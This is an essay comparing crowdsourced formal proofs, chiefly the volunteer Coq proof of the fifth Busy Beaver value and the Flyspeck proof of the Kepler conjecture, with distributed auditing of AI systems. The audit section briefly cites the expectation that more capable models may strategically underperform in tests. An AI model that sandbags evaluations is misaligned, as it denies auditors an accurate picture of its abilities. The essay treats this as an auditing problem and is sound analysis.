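# Crowdsourced machine-checked proofs as a model for distributed AI auditing

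## What a proof checker establishes and what an AI audit tries to establish

In a crowdsourced machine-checked proof, many people, often strangers, each write part of a mathematical argument, and a computer program checks every step. Mathematicians use machine checking when a proof has more cases than anyone could read. Volunteers used it to settle the fifth Busy Beaver value, which is the most steps that a very simple kind of program with five internal states can run before stopping. An earlier team used it for the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres.

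AI auditors have a problem that looks similar. One team can't examine everything, and the auditors have no special reason to trust one another or the company whose system they are examining. How much of the mathematicians' approach they can use depends on what a proof checker establishes, which is both stronger and narrower than newcomers tend to expect.

### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a proof against fixed rules of logic. People write the definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language, similar to a programming language. Examples are Coq (renamed Rocq in 2025), Isabelle, HOL Light and Lean. Leonardo de Moura created Lean in 2013, and a nonprofit, the Lean Focused Research Organization (FRO), now develops it, according to the organization's *About* page.

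Writing out every logical step by hand is tedious, so users give short commands called tactics, such as "simplify this" or "finish by linear arithmetic", and programs search for the missing steps. These programs produce a complete derivation in a much plainer language and pass it to the kernel, the small core of the proof assistant that decides whether a proof is valid. The kernel does no searching and only checks that a rule permits each step. A tactic therefore does no harm even if it is enormous, buggy or written by a stranger. If it produces a bad derivation, the kernel rejects it, as *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026), an account of a verification project in Lean, explains.

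Derivations start from axioms, which are statements the system accepts without proof. Most Lean proofs rest on three standard axioms. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, so an extra assumption that someone has slipped in will show up there. An unfinished proof will also show up, because Lean treats the word "sorry", the placeholder for a missing proof, as an axiom.

A toy theorem shows where the kernel's work stops. de Moura (2025), in *Verified Collaboration*, a set of slides, introduces Lean through the definition of an odd number, and a theorem in the same spirit takes three lines:

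1. Definition: a whole number n is odd if there is a whole number k such that n = 2k + 1.
2. Statement: the sum of any two odd numbers is twice some whole number.
3. Proof: write the two numbers as 2k + 1 and 2m + 1; their sum is 2(k + m + 1).

The kernel checks that line 3 proves line 2, given line 1. It does this by algebra for all k and m, without testing particular numbers. If the author had written 2(k + m) in line 3, the kernel would have rejected the proof.

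If the slip is in line 1 instead, so that it reads n = 2k + 2, the sum becomes 2(k + m + 2), and the kernel accepts the proof with that small change. The theorem is true, but it is about even numbers, and the kernel's output doesn't reveal the mistake. Line 2 and the definition it uses make up the formal statement, which is the theorem as written for the machine. People must compare that statement with what they meant.

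### What has to be right

In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, Pollack (1997) distinguished the question "Is it a theorem?" from the question "What theorem is it?" A machine can answer the first because it is a formal question. The second is not formal, because it requires comparing the formal statement with what people meant by it, which exists only in their heads. A sceptical reader therefore needs to read only the statement, the assumptions, and the definitions the statement depends on, directly or indirectly. The reader can skip the lemmas in between, of which there may be thousands.

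In November 2026 L. Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeros of a function tied to the prime numbers, as 175,187 machine-written Lean files with no accompanying paper. A critic named Nielsen found that a geometric condition deep inside the archive was defined as simply "True", and concluded that the archive proved nothing. In *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, Schiller (2026) did not claim to understand the mathematics, but rebuilt the archive from source in 52 hours, confirmed that its final statement is the Riemann hypothesis as defined in Lean's shared mathematical library, mathlib, and found that the theorem rests only on Lean's three standard axioms. Nielsen was right about the empty condition, but the conclusion did not follow. Including a trivial statement such as 2 = 2 does not invalidate an argument, and if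 a sound kernel accepts the whole derivation, the theorem follows from the axioms, however odd its intermediate steps look.

The trusted base of a checked result is everything that must be right for us to believe it, including the kernel, formal statement, definitions, axioms, hardware and any unchecked scripts. Schiller, for instance, trusted the compiled copy of mathlib and the Lean program as delivered. An author can list what the reader has to trust. *Resolvent Components of Completely Normal Elements and the Morgan-Mullen Conjecture* (2026) does this for an algebraic theorem. Its list consists of Lean's kernel, the named axioms (two of which are results from the literature), Lean's compiler and interpreter for 25 heavy computations that run outside the kernel, and a formal statement built on four short definitions. Factorisations and other data from outside Lean are "only checked, never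 trusted".

A kernel, like any program, can have faults. A fault that lets it accept a false statement is called a soundness bug, and Lean's developers fixed one as recently as July 2026, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). The usual defence is to re-check the proof with an independent checker, a second program written separately from the kernel. Lean can export proofs in a plain format for this purpose. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to writing such a checker, describes the job as within reach of "citizen scientists", though it takes more than an afternoon. Someone who runs several checkers only has to trust that they don't all share the same fault.

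How much of this is worth doing depends on who wrote the proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to trick the reader or the software, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious class. For those it recommends a tool called comparator. A trusted person writes the statement and leaves the proof blank. The other party submits a file, and comparator checks that its statement matches exactly, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that every configured kernel accepts it. Even then, according to the manual, the reader must trust the logic, comparator's own code, the sandbox in which the untrusted code runs, and the person who wrote the statement, and must also trust that the kernels don't all share a bug.

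### Why checking can be cheaper than finding

In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2^67 − 1 is not prime by factoring it into 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. Finding these factors reportedly took him three years of Sundays, but anyone can multiply them in a few minutes to confirm the result. The pair of factors is a certificate, which is evidence that anyone can check mechanically without trusting whoever produced it, usually with far less work than it took to find.

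Formal proofs are certificates in this sense, and finding one can be arbitrarily harder than checking it. For example, no algorithm can decide, for every pair of algebraic identities such as x·y = y·x, whether one implies the other. Yet whenever the implication does hold, some finite chain of substitutions using the first identity turns one side of the second into the other. Finding that chain may take luck, ingenuity or a great deal of computing, but a program can check a given chain by testing each step.

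Claims that something does not exist are harder to certify. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek asked whether one can colour the numbers from 1 to n with two colours so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all share a colour. They found a colouring for n = 7,824, and checking it is enough to prove that one exists. For n = 7,825 there is none. A failed search would have been weak evidence, since the search program might have had a bug. They therefore had to produce a separate record showing that the search had covered every possibility.

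Checking ordinary mathematics now takes little computing time. By de Moura's figures, more than 500 people had contributed to mathlib by May 2025, and it had grown to 1.8 million lines. On Lean Kernel Arena, a public test bench with 36 entries, Lean's official checker gets through all of mathlib in about 34 minutes of processor time, and the fastest entry needs about one minute. Those times are for proofs already in the kernel's plain language. Translating source files into that language takes longer, and it took up most of Schiller's 52 hours.

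When a computer can check proofs with little human effort, a wider range of people can work together. A traditional mathematical collaboration has fewer than ten members, who mostly share a training, often know one another, and read each other's drafts until they are satisfied. In *The Equational Theories Project*, Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) explain that this didn't work for them because they had over fifty contributors in many time zones, some without a common mathematical vocabulary, and far too much material for anyone to cross-check. When a kernel checks every proof, it doesn't matter who a contributor is. As de Moura puts it, "You don't need to trust me to use my proofs." Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes software engineers with a few free hours at the weekend filling gaps in a formal proof of the prime number theorem. Contributors also don't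 need to see the whole argument. When a team finished checking a difficult theorem of Peter Scholze's in 2022, its leader, Johan Commelin, said he could see only two steps ahead.

Such projects still require trust in the people who read the definitions, maintain the scripts that run the checks, and judge whether the theorem was worth proving. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, points out in the Simons Foundation article that Lean will certify even that 17 plus 18 equals 35.

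### What an AI audit is

An AI audit is an examination of an AI system or its developer, by someone other than the team that built it, against stated claims or standards. The auditor may be a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, which has tested models before their release, or a private organisation that the developer lets in. University groups working from outside and members of the public looking for faults at an organised event may also be auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) reserves the term for examinations with deep and secure access to information that the company does not publish. It also distinguishes verification from evaluation, which is useful for every kind of audit. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a developer's figure for the computing power used in training. Evaluation means measuring or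 characterising a system or an organisation, whether or not anyone has made a claim about it.

Auditors can test a model's behaviour by giving it inputs and recording the outputs. They can also examine its internals and how the company trained it, or review the company's practices through governance records, security arrangements and interviews with staff. Brundage and colleagues argue that testing a model in isolation cannot establish whether its developer is safe, because someone may steal the model, or the company may do harm with a system it uses only internally. Yet most outside assessments today rely on public information and public products.

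The claims under audit vary widely in how well they can be checked. "The model scores X on this test" comes closest to having a certificate, because anyone with the same model, questions and settings can rerun the test. Rerunning it doesn't establish whether the test measures the ability it is named after, which is the same problem as with line 1 of the toy theorem.

The claim "the model never does Y" is much harder to establish. A single recorded failure refutes it, and red teamers, who deliberately try to make a system misbehave to find its flaws, look for such failures. Clean trials cannot prove it. If a model fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n, which stays above 5% until p reaches roughly 3/n. So 10,000 clean trials are still compatible with a failure rate of 3 in 10,000, or 300 failures a day for a model used a million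 times daily. This calculation also makes the test look stronger than it is, because it assumes that the trials resemble real use. Attackers choose their inputs, and Brundage and colleagues expect that more capable models will become more likely to underperform strategically. The toy proof covers every odd number in one line because "odd number" has an exact definition. Auditors rarely have a definition of "harmful answer" that is nearly as exact, or a formula for how a large model responds to every possible input.

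A claim such as "the company follows procedure Z" is about what people do over months, and most of the evidence for it comes from the company itself. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, which differ in how much the auditor relies on the company's word. They place the best current practice at the lowest level. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not feasible yet.

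A proof that the kernel has accepted stays proved unless someone finds a fault in the trusted base, but an audit finding can also become outdated because a deployed AI system changes with each update to the model or the software around it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions are no longer met.

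### Four questions for any large checking effort

Bolan and colleagues found that growth made it difficult to divide up tasks, fit the pieces together, track progress, and verify contributions. These difficulties can be slightly rearranged into four questions that apply to both a proof project and an AI audit.

- How do people split the work? In a proof, an organiser can hand out separate statements, and the kernel checks that the pieces join. An auditor usually has no complete list of the ways a model can fail, so ten testers may find the same flaw while a whole class of inputs goes untouched.
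- Whom do they trust, and for what? A proof project can ignore the reputation of whoever supplies a proof and concentrate on the few people who control the definitions and the scripts. An auditor may have to trust the company for the very records under examination.
- How do errors come to light? The kernel catches a bad step in a proof, but a wrong definition waits for an attentive reader. When an auditor misses a flaw, the resulting report can look just like a report on a system without that flaw.
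- Who decides what counts as done? A proof project can count its open cases down to zero. An audit tends to end when the time, the budget or the access runs out, unless somebody with authority over both the auditor and the company has fixed a different stopping point beforehand.

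## How volunteers proved the fifth Busy Beaver value

The Busy Beaver problem asks how long a very small program can run before it stops. The programs are Turing machines, which Alan Turing devised in 1936 as a mathematical model of computation. Each has an endless tape of cells holding 0s and 1s, a head positioned over one cell at a time, and a fixed number of states, labelled A, B, C and so on. For each combination of current state and symbol under the head, a table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. Some entries may be blank, and the machine halts if it reaches one.

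The Busy Beaver value S(n) is the largest number of steps that any n-state Turing machine takes before halting, among those that do halt when started in state A on a tape of 0s. The mathematician Tibor Radó defined S in 1962 as a simple example of a function that no algorithm can compute. Anyone who knew S(n) could tell whether an n-state machine ever halts by running it for that many steps, and Turing had shown that no algorithm can do this for all machines. Individual values can still be proved, and by 1974 mathematicians had found S(1) = 1, S(2) = 6, S(3) = 21 and S(4) = 107. The next came fifty years later, in 2024, when a group of volunteers called the bbchallenge collaboration proved that S(5) = 47,176,870. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) gives the full account.

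Half of that result is easy to check. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after exactly 47,176,870 steps. Quanta Magazine's *With Fifth Busy Beaver, Researchers Approach Computation's Limits* reports that Marxen had left a search program running over a weekend and at first took the answer for a bug. Any laptop can run the machine to the end, which proves that S(5) is at least that large. Proving the other half, that no five-state machine halts later, means showing that every machine still running after that many steps will run forever.

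Nobody knew beforehand whether the fifth value could be proved. One 25-state machine searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and halts if it finds one. Proving that it runs forever would prove Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742. Deciding whether some five-state machine halts could in principle have been just as hard.

### Earlier attempts

Allen Brady published his proof of the value of S(4) in 1983. A program settled most of the machines. Brady read long printouts of the behaviour of the holdouts, the machines no method had yet settled, and determined "to the author's satisfaction" that none would ever stop. His answer was right, but readers of the paper had to trust his judgment about the holdouts.

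Georgi Georgiev, a Bulgarian systems administrator who posted online as Skelet, got much closer to S(5) than anyone expected. After two years of daily work, Georgiev had a program that took over a week to run, and in 2003 announced that all but 43 five-state machines were settled. The program was about 6,000 lines of uncommented Pascal. Justin Blanchard, a software developer who later joined the volunteers, told Quanta Magazine that anyone who tries to review it will "just give up". A few years later, Joachim Hertel claimed to have 100 machines left to settle. Hertel documented the method but, as far as Blanchard and colleagues could find, released neither the code nor the 900 proofs done by hand.

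These people mostly seem to have been right. Every machine that later needed an individual proof was either on Georgiev's list of 43 or among those Georgiev had marked as easy to prove by hand. A volunteer called savask reverse-engineered one of Georgiev's techniques, and another, Nathan Fenner, simplified it. It then became the project's second most productive method. But nobody could rely on the results in 2003, so the next people to try had to start more or less from scratch.

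### How the list of cases shrinks without losing any

A five-state table has ten entries. Each can be blank or hold one of 2 × 2 × 5 = 20 instructions, so there are 21^10 = 16,679,880,978,201 tables. Most of them differ only in entries that the machine never uses. Brady's doctoral work in the 1960s introduced a way to skip those differences, called Tree Normal Form, and it works like this:

1. Start with a table that is entirely blank.
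2. Run the machine. If it arrives at a blank entry, it has halted. Note the number of steps, then make one new machine for each way of filling in that entry, and run each of those.
3. If the machine never halts, stop there. It will never use its remaining blank entries, so every way of filling them gives the same behaviour.

The tree covers every case because any finished table defines a path down it. At each blank entry, the path takes the branch whose instruction agrees with the table. It ends at a machine that does exactly what the finished table does on a tape of 0s, so a verdict on that machine also holds for the table.

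For example, a machine with the instruction "in state A reading 0, write 0, move right, stay in A" moves right forever and never uses the other nine entries in its table, so a single verdict covers 21^9 tables, or about 794 billion. The method also ignores differences in labelling by always giving the next unused letter to the next new state, and it drops mirror images by requiring the first move to be to the right. This leaves 181,385,789 machines, of which 48,379,894 halt.

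The work was hard to divide among volunteers because new branches grow only below machines that halt, so nobody can write down the complete list without first determining whether each machine on it halts. Tristan Stérin, then a graduate student in Ireland, got round this in late 2021 by assuming the conjectured answer, S(5) = 47,176,870. Stérin's program ran each machine for up to that many steps and set aside the 88,664,064 that were still running, without trying to prove anything about them. This gave the volunteers a fixed, public list to work through. The conjecture is true if every machine on that list runs forever, and false if even one halts.

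### One machine and one decider

The volunteers used "decider" to mean an algorithm that takes a machine and returns "halts", "never halts" or "unknown". A decider must always finish, and its "halts" and "never halts" results must always be correct, but it may return "unknown" any number of times. Because no algorithm can settle every machine, the volunteers wrote several deciders for different kinds of behaviour and ran them in sequence on each machine until one returned a definite result.

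The simplest looks for loops. Take a two-state machine with these entries: A reading 0 writes 1, moves right and goes to B; B reading 0 writes 0, moves left and goes to A; A reading 1 writes 1, moves right and goes to B; B reading 1 is blank. Its first five steps, with the starting cell numbered 0, are:

| Step | State | Head position | Reads | Writes | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 0 | 1 | right |
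| 2 | B | 1 | 0 | 0 | left |
| 3 | A | 0 | 1 | 1 | right |
| 4 | B | 1 | 0 | 0 | left |
| 5 | A | 0 | 1 | 1 | right |

Steps 4 and 5 repeat steps 2 and 3, with the same states and the same symbols read, and the head starts both rounds at position 1. That is enough for the decider to return "never halts". The second round made the same moves as the first and wrote the same symbols in the same cells, so it left those cells unchanged. The third and every later round must therefore be the same, and the machine never reaches its blank entry. In a two-state table that entry has nine possible contents, so the result covers nine tables at once. If B wrote a 1 at step 2, however, the machine would reach the blank entry at step 4 and halt.

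Most loops also drift along the tape. For those, the decider checks that the head begins both rounds at the furthest cell it has visited so far, on the same side each time, with only 0s beyond it.

Proving that a machine never halts takes a broader argument when the machine never repeats itself. A configuration is a snapshot of the tape, head and state. Suppose someone can describe a set of configurations that includes the starting one, includes no halting one, and is closed under the machine's steps, so that one step from any member leads to a member. The machine then can never leave the set, so it can never halt. The set may include many configurations that the machine never reaches, which makes the method practical because a larger set is often easier to describe than the exact set of configurations reached.

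The decider based on Georgiev's technique builds such a set by recording only a few cells on each side of the head. When the head moves and a cell beyond the record comes into range, the decider tries every pattern that has already occurred on that side. If the set stops growing and no configuration in it leads to a blank entry, the machine runs forever. If a configuration does lead to one, the decider returns "unknown", because the real machine may never reach that configuration.

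The final proof settled the 181,385,789 machines as follows. The counts are from Blanchard and colleagues.

| Method | Machines settled | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Loop decider | 175,373,810 | 96.69% |
| Short patterns around the head (n-gram Closed Position Set) | 6,005,142 | 3.31% |
| Blocks that repeat on the tape (Repeated Word List) | 6,577 | 0.004% |
| Running the machine until it halts, up to 47,176,870 steps | 183 | 0.0001% |
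| Finite automata supplied as certificates, two kinds | 40 | under 0.0001% |
| Reduction to a machine already settled | 24 | under 0.0001% |
| Individual proofs | 13 | under 0.0001% |

Running the loop decider for just 130 steps settles more than 96% of the list, but some of the 40 certificates took several weeks to find by brute-force search. Each certificate uses a small automaton to describe a suitable set of configurations, and can be checked quickly. The proof contains only the certificates and a program that checks them.

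### A website, a chat server and any programming language

Stérin opened bbchallenge.org to the public in 2022. The site listed the unsolved machines and provided tools for drawing their behaviour. Volunteers added a Discord server, a forum and later a wiki. Stérin had kept each method of proving that a machine runs forever in a separate, self-contained program, so that people could work on one method without understanding the others and could check one another's results.

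Volunteers chose their own tasks. They found a kind of machine that interested them, wrote a decider and posted it. The project didn't require a particular programming language, so they produced more than 20 code repositories in C++, Rust, Haskell, Python, PHP and other languages. Most contributors had no academic post, many were under 30, and most never met. Some were anonymous, which Blanchard and colleagues believe helped people feel at ease.

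The method based on sets of configurations is an example of how ideas passed from one person to another. Marxen had described it years earlier to Shawn Ligocki, a software engineer, in a Berlin pub. Ligocki wrote a blog post about it for the project in 2022 but didn't know how to turn it into a program that covered every case. Blanchard worked that out that autumn, but his program was slow. Two other people made it fast, and within months it had settled 10 of Georgiev's 43 machines.

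This freedom led to disorder. By 2025 about 400 people had posted some 135,000 messages on Discord, and many newcomers said they felt overwhelmed. A few volunteers acted as "research maintainers" and kept track of what the group knew, a role similar to that of maintainers in open-source software. bbchallenge's *BB(5) = 47,176,870*, which announced the result, lists five research maintainers. The public count of unsolved machines also helped by showing everyone how much was left, and Blanchard and colleagues report that it clearly motivated people.

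Volunteers also duplicated work, and by the end they had proved most machines non-halting in several different ways. Some of this duplication was intentional under the group's original rules.

### Thirteen machines that needed their own proofs

The deciders left 13 machines unresolved, and these took a disproportionate share of the effort. Ten of them fall into two families of five, and the other three belong to no family.

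The five "Finned Machines" each keep three numbers on the tape as rows of marks and change them while preserving a fixed relation between them. They would halt only if that relation failed. Blanchard built certificates for them by hand. The five "Shift Overflow Counters" each run two binary counters, one at each end of the tape. When one counter overflows, the machine goes through a complicated reset. It would halt if a second overflow happened during the reset, but the proofs show that this never happens.

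Skelet #10, like the other two loners, is named after Georgiev's list. It also runs two counters, but they represent numbers as sums of Fibonacci numbers, so 17 is 13 + 3 + 1. The machine would halt if the counters ever got out of step, but they never do.

Skelet #1 turned out to be a loop. The loop decider could not have found it, because the machine behaves erratically for about 5.4 × 10^51 steps before it settles into a cycle of 8,468,569,863 steps. Ligocki and Pavel Kropitz worked this out in March 2023 by simulating the machine in large jumps. Their argument combined so many ideas that Ligocki was unsure of it for nearly five months, until Maja Kądziołka, a self-taught 21-year-old programmer who goes by mei, rewrote the proof in the proof assistant Coq. mei had been looking for an open problem to try Coq on.

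Skelet #17 was the last machine to be resolved. *Skelet #17 and the Fifth Busy Beaver Number* (Xu, 2024) describes it as a process on lists of whole numbers that starts with (0, 2, 4, 0) and halts only at lists of a particular form. Xu proved that the process turns this list into (0, 2, 4, 8, 16, 0), then into (0, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 0), and so on forever, so it never halts. The written proof takes about eight dense pages. A contributor known only as mxdys wrote a formal version, using a different proof, in almost 7,000 lines of Coq.

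### First regime: someone else has to get the same answer

From the start, Stérin wanted outsiders to be able to reproduce the results, since a single software bug could invalidate them. The project therefore required at least one other contributor to reimplement each algorithm independently and get matching results. Someone also had to prove, in ordinary mathematical prose, that the algorithm was correct. The same rules applied to the program that had produced the list of 88,664,064 machines.

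This was a big improvement on 2003. Two people who program separately, often in different languages, are unlikely to make the same mistake, and agreement over millions of machines is good evidence that neither made one. But matching outputs can't reveal a mistake in the idea that both programs implement. The project relied on people to catch those mistakes by reading the written proof, and readers miss things. The work of checking also grew with the project, because every new decider needed a second programmer and a careful reader. Replication helped even less with a machine like Skelet #1, where most of the argument was a chain of reasoning about one case. Ligocki found that reasoning hard to trust, and running the simulation again would not have made it easier to trust.

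If the program that generated the list of machines had skipped a branch of the tree, the proof would have been incomplete even if every decider had worked correctly.

### Second regime: one proof that also makes the list

Formal checking began in 2022, when Fenner checked some deciders with Dafny, a programming language whose compiler can verify a program against its specification. mei then turned to Coq, a proof assistant, and worked with Jason Yuen to prove that 12 of the 13 leftover machines never halt. The group still agreed that running the full enumeration inside a proof assistant would take too much computing. They hoped at best to apply formally checked deciders to a list of machines that people would still have to trust.

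mxdys did it anyway. Nobody on the team knew who or where mxdys was. In the spring of 2024 mxdys released a Coq development in stages, first with 82 machines left, then with only Skelet #17, and on 10 May posted a short message to say that the proof was finished. It was more than a translation of what the group already had. The loop decider and the repeated-block decider were new, and mxdys had strengthened the one based on Georgiev's technique.

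The proof, Coq-BB5, contains the tree enumeration and the deciders as programs in Coq's own language, each with a theorem about it. As Stérin explains in *Coq proof of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, the theorem for a decider states that any answer of "halts" or "never halts" is correct. The theorem for the enumeration states that S can be computed from the machines in the tree alone. Coq checks these theorems and then runs the programs. The run starts with the blank table in a queue, adds the branches below each machine that halts, and ends when the queue is empty.

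So Coq now checked that no machine was left out, which the volunteers had previously had to take on trust. The list of 88,664,064 machines and the rules about reproducing algorithms were obsolete, though almost all the ideas that people had developed under those rules went into the proof. Sceptics also no longer had more to read as the work grew, because another ten deciders would have added thousands of lines to the proof but none to the theorem's statement. It no longer mattered much that one anonymous person had assembled the proof.

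The volunteers still relied on replication for a result outside the checked proof. Radó had also asked for the largest number of 1s that a halting machine can leave on its tape, which is 4,098 for five states. The volunteers computed that number from a list exported from Coq and had three people reproduce the computation independently.

Terence Tao launched the Equational Theories Project a few months after mxdys finished, and it used a proof assistant from its first day.

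### What people still have to read

Coq-BB5 has 27,274 lines, plus another 10,553 from mei's earlier work. A reader who trusts Coq needs to read only 121 of them, in a single commented file that defines Turing machines, steps and halting and then states the theorem. According to Blanchard and colleagues, reading this file takes no expertise in Coq. Coq would not catch a wrong definition there, just as the kernel did not catch the one in the toy theorem about odd numbers.

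Once the proof compiles, Coq prints the axioms it depends on. The only one is functional extensionality, which says that two functions are equal if they give equal results for every input. Most mathematicians use this axiom without noticing. The volunteers could have removed it, but that would have complicated the proof for no real gain.

Two Coq experts at French institutions, Yannick Forster and Théo Zimmermann, reviewed the proof. According to the project's review page for *Coq-BB5* (mxdys, 2024), they agreed that the formal statement means what it should, that the proof compiles without trouble and that it uses only the one axiom. They also looked for any sign that the proof exploited a bug in Coq to get a false result accepted, a sensible precaution with an anonymous author. The announcement called the reviewers independent. Both are now co-authors of the paper, and Forster helped to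 speed up the proof, but this hardly weakens their judgement, because anyone can check the 121 public lines it concerns.

Anyone can also rerun the computer's check of the proof. The first version took 10 to 13 hours to compile on a good laptop. Splitting the tree into separate files so that 13 processor cores could share the work cut this to 3 hours, and a faster way of running Coq programs cut it to 45 minutes. The faster method requires slightly more trust, because readers must also rely on the compiler that turns the programs into native machine code.

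A soundness bug in Coq's kernel remained possible, and Stérin later looked for such bugs. They are now much less of a worry for this theorem because the proof has been translated into a second proof assistant, Lean. Marcelo Fornet used Anthropic's AI model Claude for the translation in July 2026, at first leaving out Skelet #1 and Skelet #17. The translation was completed on 25 July, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), the community's monthly bulletin. A translation protects less against a wrong definition than against a kernel bug, because it can copy the mistake, so somebody has to read the Lean statement as well.

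### Where S(6) stands

The same methods have decided nearly all of the roughly 33 billion machines in the six-state tree. In May 2023 the public list had 1,458,704 holdouts, according to BusyBeaverWiki. A year later mxdys ran C++ versions of the Coq-BB5 deciders and cut the list to 35,788. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* reports 1,303 holdouts as of 30 October 2026, or 608 if equivalent machines count as one. It also gives an informal count of 998, which presumably leaves out machines whose solutions nobody has formalised yet. mxdys wrote Coq-BB5 without AI code completion, but AI has helped to solve or formalise many of the last thousand or so six-state machines. The September 2026 issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* attributes a clear rise in solutions largely to AI solvers.

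The list is short, but some entries are very hard. Days before the S(5) announcement in 2024, mxdys and a contributor called Racheline found a six-state machine now known as Antihydra. Its behaviour can be described by a simple process that starts from 8 and repeatedly replaces the current number x with 3x/2 if x is even, or (3x − 1)/2 if x is odd. The sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, 202. Antihydra halts if the odd numbers so far ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one.

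Those nine terms include seven even numbers and two odd ones. If odd and even keep turning up about equally often, the odd numbers will never get far enough ahead for Antihydra to halt. Blanchard and colleagues estimate the chance that it ever halts at less than 1 in 10^224,000,000. That is stronger statistical evidence than any auditor could expect to have, but the machine is still a holdout because the estimate treats the sequence as random, and nobody has proved that it behaves that way. The problem resembles the Collatz conjecture, which remains unproved. The volunteers call such machines Cryptids and know of more than a dozen with six states, but luckily there were none with five.

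Confirming that a machine halts has also become difficult. Volunteers confirmed that five-state machines halt by running them. The current six-state record holder, which mxdys found in June 2025, runs for more steps than a tower of powers 2^2^2^… whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 twos. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) notes that nobody could physically write such numbers out in standard notation. Nobody can run the machine to the end, so the claim that it halts needs a proof, which the volunteers have checked in Coq.

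Splitting up a problem helps when there are too many cases for one person, but it helps much less when a single case is too hard for anyone. The number of holdouts was a good measure of progress on S(5), but it doesn't distinguish between these two difficulties, because it counts a machine that a slightly longer computer run would settle the same as one that needs new number theory. The theorem also requires every case, so if the volunteers settled everything except Antihydra, they would have a very good lower bound but still not know S(6). Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody ever will, though they know that Radó called S(4) "entirely hopeless" in 1963 and that Brady made the same prediction about S(5) in 1990.

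## The Kepler conjecture: a proof that referees could not finish checking

One computer can check the whole proof of S(5) in a single proof assistant. Ten years earlier, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture had to combine results from two proof assistants and many machines. Most of the remaining doubt about that proof concerns one of the steps that combined these results.

Johannes Kepler asserted in 1611 that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid greengrocers use to stack oranges. This arrangement, called the face-centred cubic packing, fills π/√18 of space, or about 74%. László Fejes Tóth set out a strategy for a proof in 1953 and later suggested using computers. Thomas Hales and his graduate student Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998.

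### Twelve referees

The proof consisted of about 300 pages of text and extensive computer calculations. In *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, Hales, Harrison and colleagues count more than 50,000 lines of code by Hales and another 137,000 by Ferguson. Hales and Ferguson had programmed the hardest calculations separately and compared results, as the Busy Beaver volunteers later did under their first set of rules.

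The *Annals of Mathematics* sent the papers to twelve referees, headed by Gábor Fejes Tóth, László's son. The referees did most of the work in a three-year seminar at Eötvös University. They checked specific assertions in detail and found each one essentially correct. In 2003 they reported that they were "99% certain" the proof was sound but could not verify all the computer calculations, according to experimentalmath.info's *Formal proof completed for Kepler's conjecture on sphere packing*. Hales (2024) writes in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that the referees "became exhausted and quit".

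The referees had in effect tested a sample. Their results were good evidence that Hales and Ferguson worked carefully, but weak evidence that every step was right. The proof used about a thousand inequalities. If one had been wrong, a referee who checked fifty at random would have had a 5% chance of picking it.

The *Annals* originally planned to print the paper with a caveat, but later dropped the caveat. It published an abridged version in 2005, and the full proof appeared in *Discrete and Computational Geometry* in 2006. The *Annals* editors also issued a policy on computer-assisted proofs. Under this policy, referees don't have to check code line by line and can instead examine how the authors guarded against mistakes. AI auditors do much the same when they can't test a claim about a company's model directly and review the company's procedures instead.

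Hales had already decided to have software check the entire proof instead of relying on the referees. He announced the project in January 2003 and called it Flyspeck, from the initials of "Formal Proof of Kepler". He expected it to take twenty years. The team finished on 10 August 2014, after an estimated twenty person-years of work.

### Four parts

The proof supposes that some packing beats 74% and shows that this is impossible. In outline, for balls of radius 1, it goes like this:

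1. Cut space into cells around the centres of the balls. This reduces a question about infinitely many balls to a question about one ball and its near neighbours, those with centres between 2 and 2.52 away. Each neighbour gets a score, which is 1 if it touches the central ball and falls steadily to 0 at distance 2.52. The conjecture follows if the scores never add up to more than 12.
2. Suppose that some cluster of neighbours scores more than 12. Turn it into a graph, a diagram of points and lines, with one point for each neighbour. Such a graph must satisfy a long list of conditions, and Hales called graphs that do so "tame". A program lists all the tame graphs.
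3. For each tame graph, write down inequalities that the distances and angles in the cluster would have to satisfy, and show that they have no solution.

Steps 1 and 3 also depend on the thousand or so inequalities, which involve square roots and trigonometric functions and need their own computer proofs. So the team had four things to formalise. The computing times below come from the project's official account, *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* by Hales, Adams and colleagues (2017).

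| Part | Main contributors | Proof assistant | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written mathematics | Hoang Le Truong and others in Hanoi, John Harrison, Hales | HOL Light | about 5 hours |
| List of tame graphs | Gertrud Bauer, Tobias Nipkow | Isabelle | a few hours |
| Linear programs (step 3) | Steven Obua, Alexey Solovyev | HOL Light, after early work in Isabelle | about 15 hours |
| Nonlinear inequalities | Solovyev, with Roland Zumkeller, Victor Magron and Sean McLaughlin | HOL Light, after early work in Coq | about 5,000 processor-hours |

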